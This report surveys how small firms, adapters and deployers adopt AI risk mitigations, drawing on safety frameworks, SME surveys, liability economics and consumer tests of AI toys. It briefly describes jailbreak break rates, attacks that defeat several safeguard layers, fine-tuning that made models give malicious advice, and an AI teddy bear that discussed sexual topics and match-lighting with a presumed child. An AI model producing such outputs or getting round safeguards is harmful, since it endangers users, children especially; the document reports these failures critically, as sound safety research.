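# AI risk mitigations outside the largest labs: how small firms and other actors adopt them, and how well they hold

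## Who builds and uses AI, and which mitigations each can adopt

An AI risk mitigation is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Examples include an office rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot, and training the chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes. A few very large developers, especially OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe their measures at length, and outside researchers try to break these measures and grade them. Many other organisations train, modify or use models, but there is much less evidence about what they do to reduce risk.

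The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, lists among the field's gaps the lack of evidence on how to encourage or enforce the adoption of mitigations across diverse actors. It calls for more research on how robust mitigations are in practice for different communities and organisations, including small and medium-sized enterprises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that better data on how organisations deploy models would help, but that policymakers have little access to information about what developers and deployers test or monitor.

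The mitigations an organisation can adopt depend first on its role in the chain from training a model to using it. Safeguards may well weaken as organisations get smaller, since good safety work takes money and specialists. But a ten-person firm that rents a large developer's model also gets most of that developer's safeguards, while a rich company can release a model with hardly any.

### The actors

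A developer trains models. The large developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models and employ whole teams to test them. Smaller developers often train narrower or cheaper models, with a handful of people handling everything from data to security. An adapter changes an existing model before using or releasing it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers. University groups can fill any of these roles, but they tend to release models as research outputs, without a product or customer support.

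A firm's size does not determine what it does with AI. A start-up with 40 staff may train models from scratch, while a bank with 50,000 may only deploy them. EU law counts a firm as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Among SMEs, small firms have fewer than 50 staff and micro firms fewer than ten. Small mid-caps form a separate class just above SMEs.

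### One model on its way to a chatbot

A plumbing supplier with 30 staff might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders. The developer of the underlying model chooses the training text, rewards good answers, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and tests the result. The developer can see and change nearly everything about the model but knows nothing about plumbing orders.

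Next the developer decides how to release the model. If it keeps the model on its own computers and sells access over the internet, every message passes through its systems, so it can filter and log messages, close abusive accounts, and correct the model for all its customers at once. If it publishes the weights (the trained parameters), it loses most of that control. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, then use and modify it without the original developer's oversight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*, Second Key Update).

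Suppose an adapter downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model on several thousand customer service conversations. The adapter can inspect its own data and the new model's answers, but usually not the original training data. Fine-tuning may also change behavior the adapter didn't mean to change. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. An adapter who tests only whether the chatbot handles orders well would miss such a change.

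A software company then builds the product. It writes the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, connects the model to an order database, perhaps adds a filter, and decides how long to keep the logs. Both the software company and the plumbing supplier that subscribes to the product are deployers. The supplier chooses which documents the chatbot can draw on, whether it may issue refunds, and when a human takes over. The supplier cannot retrain the model and may not know which model it is using. But its staff will probably be the first to hear that the chatbot has promised a customer a refund the supplier does not offer.

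So the failure is visible mainly to people who can repair very little, and rarely to those who could repair the model. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about the whole industry, where actors share so little information with one another that it is hard to determine which risks are most likely. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, its access to information, and its ability to respond. Under this principle, the plumbing supplier would have a duty to set sensible refund limits but not to prevent jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into dropping its refusals). The ability to respond matters a lot here, because a small firm may control a setting without having anyone who understands what it does.

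### The layers of mitigation

Training is the earliest layer of mitigation. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, reward answers that human raters approve of, or attack its own model and train it to resist those attacks. Bengio and colleagues judge data filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, but it is expensive and prone to error. An organisation that doesn't train models has to accept whatever the developer did at this layer.

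At deployment, filters screen a model's inputs and outputs. Some filters are guard models, which are separate, usually small models used only for screening. Filters need extra computing power, which burdens small operators sooner than large ones. Deployers can also limit what a system can access (sandboxing) or require a person to approve important actions. Human approval is the easiest measure for a small firm to imagine using, but people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, and nobody can approve every message in a busy chat service.

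After a model is released, its host can monitor use by searching the logs for patterns of abuse that no single message would reveal. Developers can also watermark a model's outputs, or mark the weights themselves to trace copies, although determined users can often remove such marks. Once an open-weight model is released, its original developer can do little beyond tracing.

Organisational measures include risk assessments, rules for staff, terms of use, customer identity checks, a named person in charge of each risk, and incident reports. Most require no access to the model, so every actor can adopt them. Incident reporting, though, also requires somewhere to send the reports. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents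 and sharing near misses.

| Actor | Training | Filters at deployment | Monitoring after release | Organisational measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its model | Full control | Full control | Sees all use of its own service | Release decisions, terms of use, customer checks |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Full control until release | Can supply a guard model, which users may leave out | Little beyond tracing copies | Release decisions, licence terms |
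| Adapter | Fine-tuning only | Full control if it also runs the model | Sees use only if it also runs the model | Tests before release, notes on what it changed |
| Deployer that rents a model | None | Its own filters, plus any settings the host offers | Its own logs and complaints | Staff rules, permissions, human takeover, incident reports |
| University group releasing a model | Full control of models it trains | Often none, because it runs no service | Little once the files are public | Ethics review, decisions on what to publish |

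A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines gains control over filters and logs, but takes on the work that a host would have done.

Using several layers of protection, which specialists call defence-in-depth, can stop more harmful requests than using one. Suppose a model's refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss one harmful request in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that a request gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the same odd phrasing gets past all three, the chance stays near one in ten. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several at once. A small deployer that buys its model and filter from one supplier may be closer to one in ten, since the two could miss the same requests, though this is conjecture.

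### Frontier safety frameworks

The most detailed organisational measure in use is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it promises to do if it finds them. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice create and use a biological weapon, the developer will add stronger security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time. Most frameworks focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. They give little space to the problems a small deployer is likely to face, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy.

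Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve as of December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none.

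That tally is a year old, and the number has probably grown. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review reported. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that four of the nine leading companies it covers still had no published framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

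METR checked the twelve companies' documents for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of the model weights and conditions for halting development. The number of elements did not neatly track company size. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had seven, while xAI had six, NVIDIA five and Cohere four. For developers that have not reached the frontier, METR's *Published company policies* points to an illustrative template, written by METR, that a small company could start from.

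Counting elements is a generous way to grade frameworks, since even a vague sentence can earn credit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the contents of the twelve frameworks and gave much lower marks. The median was about 18 percent, and a company that copied every leading practice from its peers would have reached 54 percent. Companies can also rewrite their commitments, so the standard the largest labs set for everyone else can change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits.

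### Adopted, disclosed, robust

Adoption, disclosure and robustness are separate facts about a mitigation, though discussions of AI safety often conflate them. An organisation has adopted a mitigation if it is in place and operating, and has disclosed it if outsiders can read what it is. A mitigation is robust if it still works when users behave unexpectedly or attackers try to defeat it. Researchers often express robustness as a break rate, the share of attempts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Even well-resourced developers do poorly on robustness. Bengio and colleagues report, citing the developers' own figures, that attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards of major models about half the time.

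A company's website can show whether it discloses a mitigation, but finding out whether the company has adopted it takes a survey, an audit or inside access, and finding out whether it is robust takes a test. Promises are weak evidence of adoption. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing their model weights. SB 53 starts with disclosure but is also meant to cover adoption and robustness. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an arrangement in which companies design and disclose their own practices and government bodies get the power to verify their claims.

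A company that has published a safety framework can still score worse on current harms than one that hasn't, as xAI and Alibaba Cloud show. Neither is a small company, but the Future of Life Institute has graded both in the same index. Alibaba Cloud has published no framework, though the institute credits it with a two-layer safety strategy, one layer run by the team behind its Qwen models and the other by the company's security team. xAI has published a framework with numerical thresholds, but the index's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and they judged the thresholds effectively non-binding. For safety frameworks, xAI got a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. For current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks and each company's record of incidents, xAI got an F and Alibaba Cloud a C-minus.

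The grades may also understate some companies' safeguards, because the reviewers worked from public material and a company survey, to which neither Alibaba Cloud nor xAI had submitted answers. A company with good safeguards that it doesn't disclose will look much like a company with none. This confusion is likely to be far more common among smaller developers, adapters and deployers, most of which have never had a reason to publish anything about their safeguards.

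## Small businesses that buy AI tools: what surveys find

Researchers usually have to survey small firms to learn how they control the AI tools they buy. Since 2024, government bodies, banks and software companies have surveyed thousands of owners and managers about AI, mostly to learn how many firms use it and what would persuade the rest to start. Far fewer questions concern mitigations, and the answers to those depend a good deal on how the questions are worded.

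### How many small firms use AI

The highest recent figure for AI use comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects economic statistics. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports that 61 percent of the firms that answered the OECD's D4SME (Digital for SMEs) survey, run from late 2025 to early 2026, use at least one AI application. Official statistics for 2025 are far lower, at 17 percent of small businesses and 30 percent of medium-sized ones.

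The sample explains much of the difference. Online platforms such as Amazon, Rakuten and Kakao passed the questionnaire to their business customers, so the firms that answered already used digital tools. Of the 2,018 responses, 1,376 came from Japan, while Finland and the United States supplied 23 each. For most results, Bianchini and colleagues give every country the same weight, so one Finnish answer counts about 60 times as much as one Japanese answer. The 61 percent appears to be unweighted, since 1,240 of the 2,018 respondents answered the questions for AI users. About three quarters of those 1,240 were Japanese. Bianchini and colleagues warn against reading the results as national figures.

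The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* is a better guide to ordinary small firms. It draws on a late 2024 survey of a representative sample of more than 5,000 SMEs in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom. Interviewers spoke to the person at each firm with the best overview of its technology, often the owner. Generative AI was used by 31 percent of the firms, ranging from 24 percent in Japan to 39 percent in Germany. The interviews are now two years old, and use has grown quickly. In official statistics, the share of small firms using any kind of AI rose from 7 percent in 2023 to 17 percent in 2025.

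Australia has the most frequent data. Its government's National AI Centre pays the research company Fifth Quadrant to survey at least 400 SMEs every month, and weights the answers to match the national mix of industries, states and firm sizes. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43 percent of these SMEs used AI between December 2025 and February 2026, down from 45 percent in the previous quarter. With about 1,200 answers a quarter, the two-point drop could easily be chance. *Beyond the Hype* (2026), from the bank NAB, reports a similar level, with around 40 percent of Australian SMEs actively using AI and another 13 percent planning to.

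Most of this use is simple. Bianchini and colleagues class 76 percent of the AI users in their sample as novices, meaning they apply ready-made tools to isolated tasks. Among firms with ready-made tools, 70 percent use them to create marketing content and 56 percent to draft documents. Only 3.6 percent of users have customised or agentic systems running across most of the business. Agentic systems carry out several steps of a task, such as managing bookings, by themselves.

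### Staff rules, human review, data controls and supplier checks

The OECD's interviews of late 2024 are the best source on rules for staff, because the sample is representative and the questions were put to firms that used generative AI. A third or fewer of these firms were training staff, setting internal guidelines, or researching copyright, legal and regulatory issues. Only 2 percent of SMEs banned generative AI altogether.

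The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025) reports, by country, how firms answered when interviewers asked, "Do employees in your company currently participate in training related to AI?" Among firms using generative AI, 11.3 percent in Japan answered yes, 23.2 percent in Germany, 24.0 percent in the United Kingdom and 29.4 percent in Canada. A course on writing better prompts would count under this wording, so the share of firms that teach staff to catch a false answer, or to keep client records out of a chatbot, is probably lower.

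Written policies look about as uncommon. Vido (2026), in *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses*, reports that 85 percent of SMEs surveyed by MYOB, a business software company, have no formal policy on AI. This looks worse than the OECD's finding, possibly because many of those firms don't use AI at all. If about 43 percent of Australian SMEs use AI, and all the firms with a policy are among them, then roughly 35 percent of users have one. This rough estimate agrees with the OECD's finding.

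The figure doubles when the question is worded differently. Bianchini and colleagues report that 70 percent of the AI users they surveyed have an "AI strategy". They asked about the firm's "AI integration process" and counted a firm as having a strategy if that process came from management, staff, outside experts or the online platforms it uses. A shop that switches on whatever AI features its sales platform offers could therefore be included in the 70 percent without having any rules about them.

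The Australian tracker is the most useful source on human review. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* prints its questionnaire, which lists ten practices, including protecting customer data, testing AI systems regularly and setting guidelines on which tasks AI may do. The most common practice among current users is checking AI outputs before they affect customers, and Saadeldin reports that about half do this. Far fewer tell customers how they use AI or have a process for customers to raise concerns. The lack of such a process is a problem for a firm like the plumbing supplier with a chatbot, which would rely on complaints to learn that the chatbot was making up refunds.

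Even the figure of one half may be too high. The option on the questionnaire begins "We/We will check AI results", so a manager who reads every answer and one who plans to start next year can tick the same box. The National AI Centre also puts the question to firms that only intend to adopt AI within twelve months. Saadeldin's figure leaves those firms out, but it could still include current users who only intend to check results.

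Data controls are harder to assess, because the OECD's latest survey covers digital security in general and has no results on AI-specific safeguards. Its figures are still relevant because an AI office assistant that searches company files can reach whatever the employee using it has permission to open, which makes careless permissions easier to exploit or to discover by accident. Bianchini and colleagues found that 60 percent of firms used secure passwords and 57 percent used two-factor authentication, but only 13 percent regularly reviewed which staff could access which information. They also found that 12 percent had formal security training, and 7 percent had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. Overall, 46 percent had minimal security measures or none. Indifference is unlikely to explain this, since 78 percent expressed concern about misuse of AI and automated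 systems.

Checks on suppliers may be the weakest area. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) draws on a separate online survey of 418 organisations with at least 20 staff that were using or installing AI in April and May 2025. Respondents, who were people who decide on AI strategy, marked which of 45 practices their organisation had carried out. Only 21 percent of organisations had assessed a vendor's performance claims before using a model whose workings they could not see. No other practice was less common, and even in the group with the best overall scores, half had not done it.

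For a firm that buys everything ready-made, this is a serious omission, because without a check it doesn't know what protection it gets from the supplier. The low figure may partly reflect the wording, since an organisation with no plans to use such a model had no reason to tick the box. But a tendency to overclaim probably raised the figure. In the same survey, 49 percent said they kept comprehensive documentation of AI development, including model architecture and training procedures, although generative AI and chatbots were among the technologies they used most often, and organisations usually buy those. Respondents also rated their organisations' ability to build responsible AI at 7.4 out of 10 on average, while the index, which awards points even for practices that are only planned, came to 43 out of 100.

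All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody visited the firms to see whether the person checking outputs catches the errors. The figures are at best evidence that firms adopted the mitigations, and they don't measure how well the mitigations hold.

### Barriers to using AI and barriers to using it safely

Researchers have measured barriers mostly among firms that do not use AI, or for digital tools of every kind.

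| Barrier | Share of firms | Who answered, and about what |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 39% maintenance, 37% hardware, 23% training | All firms in the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, on digital tools in general |
| Time | 38% lack time for training | The same firms, on digital tools in general |
| Skills | 50% | Non-users in the OECD interviews of 2024, on adopting generative AI |
| Lack of information | 19% do not know how to use AI in their business | Australian SMEs, as reported by Saadeldin |
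| Unclear law | 54% worry about copyright, legal or regulatory issues | Non-users in the OECD interviews |
| Data | 52% worry about what happens to information they enter | Non-users in the OECD interviews |
| Trust | 65% distrust AI decisions or want to keep human control | Australian non-users, as reported by Saadeldin |
| Relevance | 57% and 54% | Non-users in the OECD interviews and in Australia |

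Several of these barriers are judgments about risk. A dental practice might avoid chatbots because it can't tell where patient data would end up. That choice avoids the risk completely, but research on adoption counts it as a barrier. If a government overcomes that caution with reassurance alone, the practice will start using AI without any additional safeguards.

*Drivers of AI adoption and investment intentions* (2026), a study by the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, finds the same mixture in Ireland. It separates gaps in knowledge from operational barriers such as access to finance, skills and security concerns. Differences in what firms knew about AI and its benefits helped explain which firms already used it and which planned to invest. The operational barriers mattered strongly for plans to invest. The study recommends making firms more aware of the benefits and providing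 a stable regulatory and security environment. Greater awareness of the benefits should increase the number of users, but there is little reason to think it would lead users to check a chatbot's answers.

Firms that already use AI can face barriers to making that use safer, and the evidence on these barriers is clearest for training. Across OECD countries, people most often cite pressure of work as their reason for not taking job-related courses. A firm of four people that sends one on a two-day course loses a quarter of its staff for two days. The OECD adds that small firms pay more per worker for training and may fear that a competitor will hire away workers they have trained.

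Ten years ago, a firm that wanted AI generally needed someone who could handle data and models, and that person would also have had some idea of how the system might fail. Tools have become easier to use, so a firm can now adopt a chatbot without such a person, but noticing a confidently worded wrong answer still takes about as much skill as before. Many firms fill this skill gap informally. In the D4SME survey, 32 percent met their digital skill needs by searching the internet, 24 percent by asking friends and family, and 21 percent by asking generative AI, so some owners may be getting their advice about AI from the tools themselves.

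Unclear law may keep a firm from adopting AI, and it leaves a firm that has adopted AI unsure which precautions would be enough. Only 13 percent of D4SME respondents named regulation as an obstacle to using digital tools, far fewer than named cost or time. But when asked what government help they wanted, 35 percent chose simpler rules and compliance procedures, and 23 percent chose guides, templates or tools for new digital regulations. Governments publish guidance, and some offer certificates, but small firms may never hear of them. Among respondents that had received no public support for digitalisation, 65 percent did not know it existed.

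Interviews with owners and managers are a poor measure of how many employees use chatbots without asking, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. The OECD's interviewers counted a firm as a user if the respondent or a colleague used generative AI, so they captured informal use only when the respondent knew about it. Few firms forbid AI, and most of those that use it have no guidelines, so much of what employees do with it is neither approved nor forbidden. A rule against unauthorised tools has little effect until someone is responsible for authorising them.

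Competition pushes firms to adopt AI but not to mitigate its risks. Half the D4SME respondents thought they risked falling behind competitors if they did not use AI more, as did about three quarters of those already using it. A firm without an AI tool may lose an order to a faster rival, but it will seldom lose one for lacking a written AI policy unless a large customer demands to see it.

### The fixed cost of a safety programme

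Some mitigations cost about the same whatever the size of the firm. Someone has to read the supplier's terms, work out which laws apply, write a policy, set up a way to record incidents and keep all this up to date. If a reasonable programme, including part of an employee's time and some outside advice, costs €50,000 a year, that is 5 percent of turnover for a firm with a turnover of €1 million, 0.1 percent at €50 million (the EU's turnover ceiling for an SME) and 0.005 percent at €1 billion. Many firms with a turnover of €1 million earn less than 5 percent in profit, so the programme could use up all of it.

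The calculation exaggerates the gap, because a company with €1 billion in sales would need a larger programme to cover more systems and more countries' laws. Even if it spent €5 million, that would be 0.5 percent of its sales, a tenth of the small firm's share.

Other mitigations take more work the more a firm uses AI. Checking ten AI-written letters a day takes roughly a tenth of the time needed to check a hundred. One would expect small firms to favour measures of this kind, and the Australian figures fit that expectation, since checking outputs is the most common practice in the monthly tracker. Evaluating a supplier's chatbot, however, takes much the same work whether five people will use it or five thousand. It would make little sense for every small customer of one supplier to repeat that work, so a shared evaluation could help small firms more than requiring each one to do its own.

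### When the harm is larger than the firm

Even a firm that can afford the programme may have too little reason to buy it. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award against it. Such a firm has an incentive to prevent only the part of the harm it would have to pay for.

Suppose a small company's AI tool helps clinics decide which patients to see first. A bad failure would cause €10 million of harm, and a €50,000 safety programme would cut the yearly chance of such a failure by one percentage point. The programme is worth 0.01 × €10 million, or €100,000 a year, to society, which is twice its cost. But the company can lose no more than its €1 million in assets, so the programme is worth only 0.01 × €1 million, or €10,000 a year, to the company. That is a fifth of the cost,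 so an owner who cares only about money will decline it.

More generally, if the programme costs *c* and reduces the probability of a harm of size *h* by *d*, society should want it when *d* × *h* is greater than *c*. A firm with assets *a* will want it when *d* multiplied by the smaller of *h* and *a* is greater than *c*. With the numbers above, a firm needs more than €5 million in assets before the programme pays for itself. Many SMEs own more than that, so the problem depends on the size of the harm relative to the firm's assets, not on whether the firm counts as an SME. An accident costing €100 billion would make nearly every company in the world judgment-proof.

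The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing. Suppose the yearly chance of harm is 2 percent without the programme and 1 percent with it, and that courts treat the programme as reasonable care. Adopting it then saves the company an expected 0.02 × €1 million, or €20,000, a year. That is double the benefit under strict liability but still less than the programme's €50,000 cost. The threshold for adopting it falls from €5 million in assets to €2.5 million. This incentive depends on the firm knowing what courts will accept as reasonable care, and many small firms don't know that for AI tools.

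Insurance could close the gap. If the company had to insure the whole €10 million, an insurer that just covered its expected losses would charge €200,000 a year without the programme and €100,000 with it. The company would then save €100,000 in premiums by spending €50,000 on the programme, which is the choice society would want. A law or a large customer would have to require the policy, because the company's own expected loss without insurance is only €20,000 and it would not buy the policy voluntarily. Insurers must also be able to check what firms do, or they will charge the same premium to a firm that follows its safety policy and to one that has only downloaded a template.

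Compulsory insurance would cost the company €150,000 a year, including the programme, and might drive it out of the market. By Shavell's reasoning, this is sometimes the right result, because a firm profits at other people's expense if its product can't earn enough to cover the harm it is expected to cause. But a badly priced premium would also drive out small firms with useful products and good safeguards.

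A different reply is that few small firms face harms on this scale. Most of the AI users that Bianchini and colleagues surveyed do simple things such as writing advertisements and drafting documents. If the worst a tool is likely to cause is €20,000 of mistaken refunds, a firm with €1 million in assets will bear the whole loss, and the judgment-proof problem disappears. The €50,000 programme would then be a waste for everyone, and a sensible refund limit would do more good. A small firm with few mitigations is therefore not necessarily negligent. But simple uses can still cause great harm. Pasting a thousand patients' records into a free chatbot takes no technical skill, and Bianchini and colleagues did not record what information firms enter into their tools.

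Owners of small firms may also watch their AI tools more closely than the calculation suggests. In a firm of five people, the owner may read what the AI has written before a customer does, and will often hear about a mistake the same day. A manager in a large corporation may have moved to another post before a failure is discovered. If the small firm went bankrupt, its owner would lose a job and future income as well as the firm's assets, which raises the real stake above €1 million. But close attention helps only against errors the owner can recognise. A shopkeeper will spot a wrong price in an advertisement at once but could easily miss a subtle bias in a tool that ranks job applicants.

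### What large companies acknowledge and do

Large companies do not necessarily do better. Saeri and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks the world's largest companies acknowledge in public. They found that 32 percent of the 100 largest acknowledged none, and they estimated the share at 62 percent for the largest 1,000. These figures imply that about 65 percent of the companies ranked from 101 to 1,000 acknowledged no AI risk, roughly twice the share in the top 100, even though all of them could easily afford a €50,000 programme.

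A company's acknowledgement of AI risks is a weak sign that it is mitigating them. Its lawyers can add a paragraph on AI to its public reports without anyone changing how the company uses AI. That paragraph may protect the company against investors who later complain that they weren't warned, while doing nothing for its customers. Conversely, a bank may have tested its models for years under general risk rules without ever mentioning AI as a separate danger. The largest companies also publish more about everything, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

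The 62 percent figure also can't be compared with the OECD's finding that a third or fewer of small firms have guidelines. Saeri and colleagues measured what companies say publicly about risk, while the OECD's interviewers collected private accounts of practice. Most small firms publish no annual report in which they could mention a risk, so nearly all of them would fail a test of public acknowledgement, including those whose owners carefully check every output.

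Fifth Quadrant asked Australian organisations of different sizes the same questions, which allows a fair comparison. Organisations with 20 to 99 staff had carried out an average of 13 of the 45 practices, compared with 16 for those with 1,000 or more. Index scores rose steadily with size, from 40 to 47 out of 100. The difference was larger at the top of the scale, with 21 percent of the biggest organisations in the leading group compared with 9 percent of the smallest.

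The smaller organisations most often reported guidelines (42 percent), a programme to inform and support staff (41 percent) and ways for a human to intervene in critical decisions (39 percent), all slightly above the average for the whole sample. The biggest organisations most often reported documentation of AI development (57 percent), reviews of training data and algorithms for bias (46 percent) and materials explaining how their systems reach decisions (46 percent). The difference could be because small firms choose measures that need little specialist work, or because they build less AI of their own and so have less to document.

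Longer experience may explain part of the gap in scores. Among organisations already using AI, 35 percent of the biggest had done so for at least four years, compared with 12 percent of the smallest, and experienced users scored 12 points higher than newer ones. Each of these two size groups had about 100 organisations, so a difference of a few percentage points on any single practice could be due to chance. The survey also left out firms with fewer than 20 staff, where fixed costs are the heaviest burden and owners supervise the work most closely.

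## Makers of AI toys built on another company's model

Anyone can buy a talking toy and see how it answers, without relying on a survey in which firms can overstate their safeguards. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of four AI toys. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that the small maker FoloToy ships from China, had the worst results. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that FoloToy paid to use. FoloToy was therefore a deployer, like the software company that built the plumbing supplier's chatbot, and testing its bear is a good way to see how much of a large developer's safety work reaches a small firm's customers.

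### Four toys, three of them working

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys to test for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*: Kumma, Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket with no connection to xAI's model of that name), a wheeled robot called Miko 3, and Robot MINI, which lost its internet connection too often for them to test it. Curio sells Grok for ages 3 to 12, and Miko sells its robot for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma.

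The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 where the toy allowed it, which Kumma did not. They also looked at what data each toy collected about a child and what a parent could control.

| | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 (Miko) | Kumma (FoloToy) |
|---|---|---|---|
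| Dangerous objects | Refused most questions, but gave a location for plastic bags | Refused most, but gave locations for matches and plastic bags | Suggested places to look for pills, plastic bags, knives and matches |
| Mature topics, short talks | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Mature topics, long talks | Kept to its limits | Kept at most a few prompts in memory, so no long talk developed | Discussed many sexually explicit topics |
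| What parents could see | Full transcripts | Summaries, with inaccurate times | Nothing |

In one conversation that began with the cartoon Peppa Pig, a researcher mentioned kink, and Kumma explained the term, listed sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In longer sessions, the bear brought up further sexual topics unprompted, including teacher-student role play. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. But a child might repeat an overheard word, and Kumma continued with sexual topics after little more than that.

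The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, and Murray and colleagues present their results as a sample. The results show that failures can happen, but not how often. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that studies children and technology, tested Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem and judged 27 percent of the outputs unsuitable for children, although all three toys had safeguards for sensitive topics. That percentage depends heavily on what the testers chose to ask, so it is a poor estimate of how often a child would hear unsuitable outputs in ordinary play.

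### What the maker rents and what it has to add

A toy maker that sends a child's words to GPT-4o gets the refusals OpenAI trained into the model. It must also follow OpenAI's usage policies, which require customers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its service for violations and provides tools for detecting harmful content.

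Of these, only the refusal training and the monitoring come automatically. The maker has to obey the usage policy and connect the filter for them to protect a child. Murray and colleagues could not determine whether OpenAI required its customers to use its tools. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy later told PIRG it didn't use OpenAI's filters and had built its own moderation system.

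OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, so a toy maker can't assume that anyone has adjusted the model for a five-year-old. The maker itself has to decide which subjects are unsuitable at which age and test the finished toy in long conversations. It also needs parental controls and a way to hear about failures.

Curio's transcripts show that a toy company can provide useful parental oversight. Miko let parents block up to 15 words or phrases, but its advertised screen-time limit cost extra and applied only to part of the phone app. The robot kept running after the testers' 30-minute limit passed. The app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers used the robot for more than an hour. None of the toys alerted parents when a conversation became worrying.

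Incidents are harder to handle for a toy than for a chatbot that answers questions about orders, because a customer who doesn't get a promised refund will complain, but a four-year-old is unlikely to report that a toy bear explained how to light a match. FoloToy gave parents no record of conversations that might have alerted them. The company also didn't get a parent's consent before its bear began recording, although American privacy law requires this before companies collect a child's data.

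### How the protection weakened

Much of what Kumma said would have been an ordinary answer to an adult. The bear said that knives are kept in kitchen drawers, and its remarks about kink focused on trust and consent. GPT-4o may have been doing roughly what OpenAI trained it to do, but for a user it was not meant to serve. Telling a model to talk like a friendly bear changes its tone but not necessarily the information it gives. The persona can even make dangerous instructions easier for a small child to follow, as it did in one test when Kumma called the user "little buddy" and compared striking a match to strumming a tiny guitar.

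Long sessions add to the danger. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A chatbot typically receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so once the talk turns sexual, the model has more and more sexual text to continue. Kumma also asked follow-up questions, which encouraged the user to continue with any topic.

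Longer conversations would be riskier even if a toy's safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 200 chance of being unsuitable. The chance of at least one unsuitable reply is about 5 percent over ten replies and 39 percent over a hundred, so a maker that tests only short conversations will probably miss the fault. Miko 3 had some protection because it retained almost nothing between prompts, which made the robot duller but gave conversations little chance to escalate. A maker does not need an AI specialist to limit a toy's memory as a safeguard.

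Kumma's owners could also switch the bear's model on FoloToy's website. The bear gave the detailed match-lighting instructions while running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and had the explicit conversations while running GPT-4o. Its refusals varied with the model, so testing it with one model gave little evidence of how it would behave with another.

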